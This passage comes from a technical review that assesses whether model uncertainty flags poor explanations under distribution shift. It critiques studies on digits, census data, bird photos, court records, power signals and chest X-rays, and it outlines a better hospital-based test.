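For the other illustration, they trained LeNet, a small neural network, to recognise handwritten digits. They used only 2,000 of the 60,000 training images, "to avoid having an overly performant model". They took the most uncertain of the 10,000 test digits and showed its counterfactual, a training digit with a different label. They say this explanation should clearly be rejected, and add that an out-of-distribution sample can't lead to a reliable explanation.

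But the image comes from the standard test set. The model may have been uncertain about it partly because 58,000 training images were left out, and those images come from the same distribution as the 2,000 it was trained on. The example illustrates epistemic uncertainty well, but it doesn't involve a distribution shift.

Zhu and colleagues don't compare either explanation with one that the rule would keep. The counterfactual for a clear 7 would also be some other digit, perhaps a 9, and a user might find that no more helpful. They also show only one extreme case, which is weak evidence about a rule that rejects many inputs. If the rule rejected 30% of the test digits, it would withhold 3,000 counterfactuals.

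### Calling inputs out of distribution because they are uncertain

*Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, about 2021) reports that explanations are much poorer for out-of-distribution inputs, but the study used the models' own uncertainty to decide which inputs were out of distribution.

The study trained ensembles of boosted trees and of neural networks, giving each member a different random subset of the training data, and measured how much the members' predictions varied for each test input. An input counted as out of distribution if this variance exceeded the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. The study also tried a version based on unusually low confidence.

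A rule like this will flag some inputs as out-of-distribution in almost any dataset. Suppose the uncertainty scores follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. The cutoff is then about three times the average score, and 4.8% of inputs score above it even if every input comes from the training distribution.

The table shows the results for the Adult dataset, census records with income as the label. Variance is how much a feature's score differs between ensemble members, in thousandths. Faithfulness is the correlation between the features' scores and the change in the prediction when each feature is hidden.

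| Explanation method | Variance, other inputs | Variance, uncertain inputs | Faithfulness, other inputs | Faithfulness, uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20.00 | 46.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 20.35 | 19.97 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

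The variance of the Shapley values was four to six times as high for the uncertain inputs, but this is partly a result of how Shaikhina and colleagues chose those inputs. If two models both have an average prediction of 0.5, and one predicts 0.9 for an input while the other predicts 0.5, their Shapley values must add up to 0.4 and 0, the differences from that average. At least one feature must therefore have different scores in the two models. In general, if the models share an average prediction, $V$ is the variance of their predictions for an input and $d$ is the number of features, then

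$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}[\phi_i] \;\ge\; \frac{V}{d^2}$$

Choosing inputs with a high $V$ raises the minimum on the right. The argument is therefore circular, because the inputs are selected for disagreement between models, which then reappears as disagreement between explanations.

The inequality doesn't account for every result. For predictions between 0 and 1, $V$ is at most 0.25, so with the table's 12 features the minimum is at most about 0.0017. The variance for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, was far above that minimum in both groups. Its increase is therefore a real finding, but it concerns uncertain inputs, not shifted ones. SmoothGrad's variance was also far above the minimum. It didn't increase on this dataset, but it did on datasets about criminal reoffending and breast cancer.

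The differences in faithfulness were tiny, though some were statistically significant. More surprisingly, average faithfulness was about zero even for inputs on which the models agreed. The test was probably too weak to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, although the result, taken literally, means that exact Shapley values were useless for predicting which features matter when hidden.

Shaikhina and colleagues motivate their work with an example of real distribution shift. A data scientist at an insurance company finds that some of her models rely on driving history, which is available only for existing customers, and worries that the models won't work for people switching from another insurer. Comparing new customers with existing ones would have been a much better test, because whether a customer is new doesn't depend on any model's uncertainty.

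### Why noise is a poor substitute for a new hospital

Mikriukov and colleagues avoid this circularity by creating the shift themselves. They add noise, delete values and shuffle features, as described earlier. These changes are easy to control, but they differ from the shift that comes with a new hospital, season or class.

Adding noise to each feature independently tends to break the relationships between features, whereas a real shift can leave them intact. In the earlier two-sensor machine, an ensemble of linear models had a variance of 0 during an overload, when both sensors read three times their usual maximum. By the same formula, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each sensor produces an average variance of $0.04\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the spread of the models' initial weights. Testing with noise would therefore suggest that the ensemble can detect shifts,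 even though it misses the overload.

Stronger noise also tends to make a model worse, while a new hospital can change several things at once. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUROC for recognising ten findings rose from 0.829 on the NIH images to 0.893 on the Hanoi images. Cleaner labels probably explain part of the improvement, because the Hanoi labels came from the consensus of five radiologists, while the NIH labels came from text mining of reports.

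Noise can't simulate a new class either, since a noisy image of a cat still shows a cat. The noise experiments measured stability by comparing each explanation with the one for the clean version of the same input. Data from a patient at a new hospital has no clean version, so a study of real shift needs another way to judge the explanation.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* describes an experiment that gradually rotated and rescaled the correlations among a small network's inputs, a more structured artificial shift than noise. An explainer fitted to the original data became steadily less faithful as the shift grew. This supports the idea that shift can damage explanations, at least for explainers that need training, but it doesn't show whether high uncertainty would have identified the damaged explanations.

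### Explanations of images from new sources

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) paired datasets from known sources. It compared CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, with three sets of shifted data: another collection of North American birds (NABirds), 50 non-animal classes from a general image collection, and distorted copies of the CUB photographs.

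They evaluated explanations with insertion and deletion scores. Insertion adds regions of the image in order of their supposed importance and records the probability of the predicted class. Deletion removes regions in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, so a good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. These are the results for one existing method, before they tried to improve it:

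| Images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.684 | 0.065 |
| NABirds | 0.372 | 0.034 |
| Distorted CUB birds | 0.142 | 0.025 |
| Non-animals | 0.105 | 0.045 |

Gupta and colleagues write that the scores drop by up to 40% under shift, but some insertion scores fell by much more, and the deletion scores improved (lower is better). Both scores depend on the model's confidence. If a model becomes half as confident at every step, both scores halve, even if the explanation ranks the regions just as well. On NABirds, insertion fell to 54% of its original value and deletion to 53%, which is almost exactly what lower confidence alone would produce. For the other two shifts, insertion fell by much more than deletion, so the explanations themselves may have become worse.

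The method estimates uncertainty by adding noise to the network's weights and measuring how unusual its gradients are compared with those for training images. It uses this score to choose which regions of an image to highlight. With one way of dividing the images, it raised the insertion score on NABirds from 0.523 to 0.556.

They don't test whether the most uncertain images have the worst explanations, or whether rejecting those images would improve the average quality of the remaining explanations, although they had the data to check. Their score would need some changes before it could be used in a rejection rule, because they rescale it within each batch so that the highest value is always 1. Even a batch of ordinary CUB photographs would therefore contain one with the maximum uncertainty.

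### Courts, states and power grids

In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, an earlier study of natural shifts, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) used records of defendants from two state courts, students from two school districts and patients from two counties. They built an explanation of a neural network from one group, then measured how often the explanation and the network made the same prediction in each group. For LIME, agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.64 between the two courts. Across the three datasets, it fell by 15% to 19% for LIME and 12% to 18% for SHAP.

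These explanations were summaries of the whole network, assembled from local explanations of a few representative people. The results therefore show that an old summary can become inaccurate for new people, but not that a fresh explanation of a new person's prediction would be bad. Lakkaraju and colleagues also did not measure uncertainty.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) used explanations to detect the shift itself. They trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. For each state, they trained a second classifier to tell from the SHAP values alone whether a person came from the original or the new data. An AUROC near 0.5 for this classifier would mean the model was using its features in much the same way on both. California in 2018 was closest to the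 original data, and Puerto Rico was furthest.

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with uncertainty only on artificial data. The detector looks for differences between whole datasets, so it wasn't designed to decide whose explanation to withhold. A change in SHAP values also doesn't mean the new explanations are bad. If citizenship status varies more in one state than in another, its SHAP values should change.

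*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) measures both uncertainty and explanations on independently labelled shifts. Its classifier identifies disturbances in an electricity supply. The shifted inputs were 1,500 signals at unusual frequencies and 104 short segments from 26 field recordings. Predictive uncertainty distinguished the field segments from ordinary signals better than the variation in explanations across plausible models did.

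Prediction uncertainty and variation in explanations are therefore not interchangeable, even when both come from the same set of plausible models. But the comparison only tested detection of the field recordings and did not assess the quality of their explanations. The 104 segments were also not all independent, since up to four came from the same recording.

### Heat maps at three hospital sites

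The study by Chapagai and colleagues comes closest to a proper test. They specified their hypotheses in advance and evaluated 303,768 decisions per network. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly its heat map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the highlighting inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

If 80% of the highlighting falls inside a chest that fills half the image, $E$ is 1.6. Highlighting spread evenly over the whole image gives 1.

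Well-placed heat maps mostly don't identify correct findings. Adding $E$ to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011. For one of the two networks, findings with more concentrated heat maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi.

One of their secondary results is more relevant to a rejection rule. Among the findings the networks predicted, confidence and $E$ were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.15 and 0.15), so withholding the heat maps of the least confident findings would have done little to improve how well the remaining heat maps were placed.

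This is evidence against using confidence to reject explanations, but only indirect evidence against using epistemic uncertainty. The quality measure is also easy to satisfy. For one network, fewer than 3% of heat maps scored below 1, and a map can highlight the chest without highlighting the disease.

### Nobody has the correct explanations

When a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere, radiologists can supply the correct diagnoses but not the correct explanations, because those would have to describe what happens inside the model. Researchers therefore use substitutes for correct explanations, and distribution shift makes most of these less reliable.

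One substitute is to ask people what matters in an image. Chapagai and colleagues compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings at Stanford. With the better network, the heat map's brightest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% when other radiologists marked a point. This measures plausibility, and it works only when the predicted label could be correct, because nobody can outline the evidence for "dog" in a picture of an airplane.

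Insertion and deletion scores don't require annotations, but they change with the model's confidence, as the bird photographs show. They also rely on partly blank images, which raise the earlier problem of unnatural queries.

Support would be the most relevant property to measure, for instance by counting the training examples near each input. But non-specificity also depends on how close those examples are, so comparing it with support would be circular, much like using disagreement both to select inputs and to judge their explanations.

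One way around this is to withhold a group of data from training. A researcher could train a model without any X-rays from one hospital, explain its predictions for some of that hospital's patients, then retrain it with the hospital's other X-rays included. If the explanations change much more than they do after retraining on the original data with a new random seed, the original explanations probably lacked support. This would take a lot of computation, and it wouldn't work well for new classes. If a model labeled an airplane "dog" before it was trained on airplanes, it would no longer do so afterward, so there would be no second explanation of the "dog" label to compare with the first.

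### When few inputs are shifted

When shifted inputs are rare, even a fairly good detector will flag more ordinary inputs than shifted ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are shifted, and an uncertainty threshold flags 80% of the shifted inputs and 10% of the ordinary ones. It then flags 80 shifted inputs and 990 ordinary ones, so only 7.5% of the 1,070 flagged inputs are shifted.

The same threshold looks very different when shifted inputs are more common:

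| Share of inputs that are shifted | Shifted inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that are shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

This threshold would look excellent on a benchmark with equal numbers of shifted and ordinary inputs, because 89% of the inputs it flagged would be shifted. If only 1% of 10,000 inputs were shifted, it could match that percentage only by limiting false alarms to about 10 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, a rate of 0.1%.

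The flag is still informative when only 1% of inputs are shifted, since a flagged input is 7.5 times as likely to be shifted as a randomly chosen one. Some shifts also affect every new input, as when a hospital replaces its only scanner.

If the explanations for the 990 ordinary inputs are good, the rule withholds all 990 to catch at most 80 bad ones, but it could still be useful if those 990 are poor.

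### What an adequate test would need

The existing studies have complementary gaps:

| Study | What determined which inputs were shifted | How it judged explanations | What it used uncertainty for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (the two illustrations) | No shift | By looking at one example from each dataset | Rejecting explanations |
| Shaikhina and colleagues | Uncertainty or confidence | Variation across models, faithfulness and others | Defining the groups |
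| Mikriukov and colleagues | Artificial changes to inputs | Mainly stability | Rejecting explanations |
| Gupta and colleagues | Source of the image, or distortion | Insertion and deletion | Choosing image regions |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Court, school district or county | Agreement with the model | Nothing |
| Mougan and colleagues | State and year | It did not | Detecting artificial shifts |
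| *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations* | Frequency or field recording | Variation across models | Detecting shift |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Hospital | Placement of the heat map | Detecting errors, using confidence |

The chest X-rays could support a better test. Researchers would train an ensemble on the NIH images and set the uncertainty threshold to flag 10% of held-out NIH images. They would fix this threshold before looking at any results from Stanford or Hanoi, because thresholds can fail in a new hospital even when the model still ranks patients well. For example, one network that Chapagai and colleagues tested used thresholds chosen on NIH data and detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but less than 1% at Stanford.

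The researchers would then compare the heat maps that the rule withholds with those it keeps, using measures that don't depend on the ensemble's disagreement. To measure plausibility, they would compare the maps with radiologists' outlines. To measure faithfulness, they could check whether removing the highlighted regions changes the prediction more than removing random regions of the same image. Comparing against random regions would partly correct for differences in confidence.

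This comparison would need to be made within each hospital, because pooling the hospitals could produce the same kind of misleading correlation as averaging across noise levels. Testing at several hospitals would also show whether the relationship reverses between them.

The test should also compare the rule with simpler ones. If rejecting the same number of explanations based on confidence alone works equally well, estimating epistemic uncertainty is unnecessary for this purpose. The comparison should also include distance from the training data, with random rejection as a baseline. To test semantic shift, the researchers could leave one disease out of training, but they couldn't then use radiologists' outlines to judge whether a heat map justified the wrong diagnosis.

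Such a test would need more annotations than are available. Stanford has 827 outlined findings, so withholding 10% of their heat maps would give 83 withheld maps to compare with the other 744. If about half of all heat maps hit the outlined area, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between the two groups could easily be due to chance. That margin would be somewhat larger in practice, because many of the findings come from the same X-rays.
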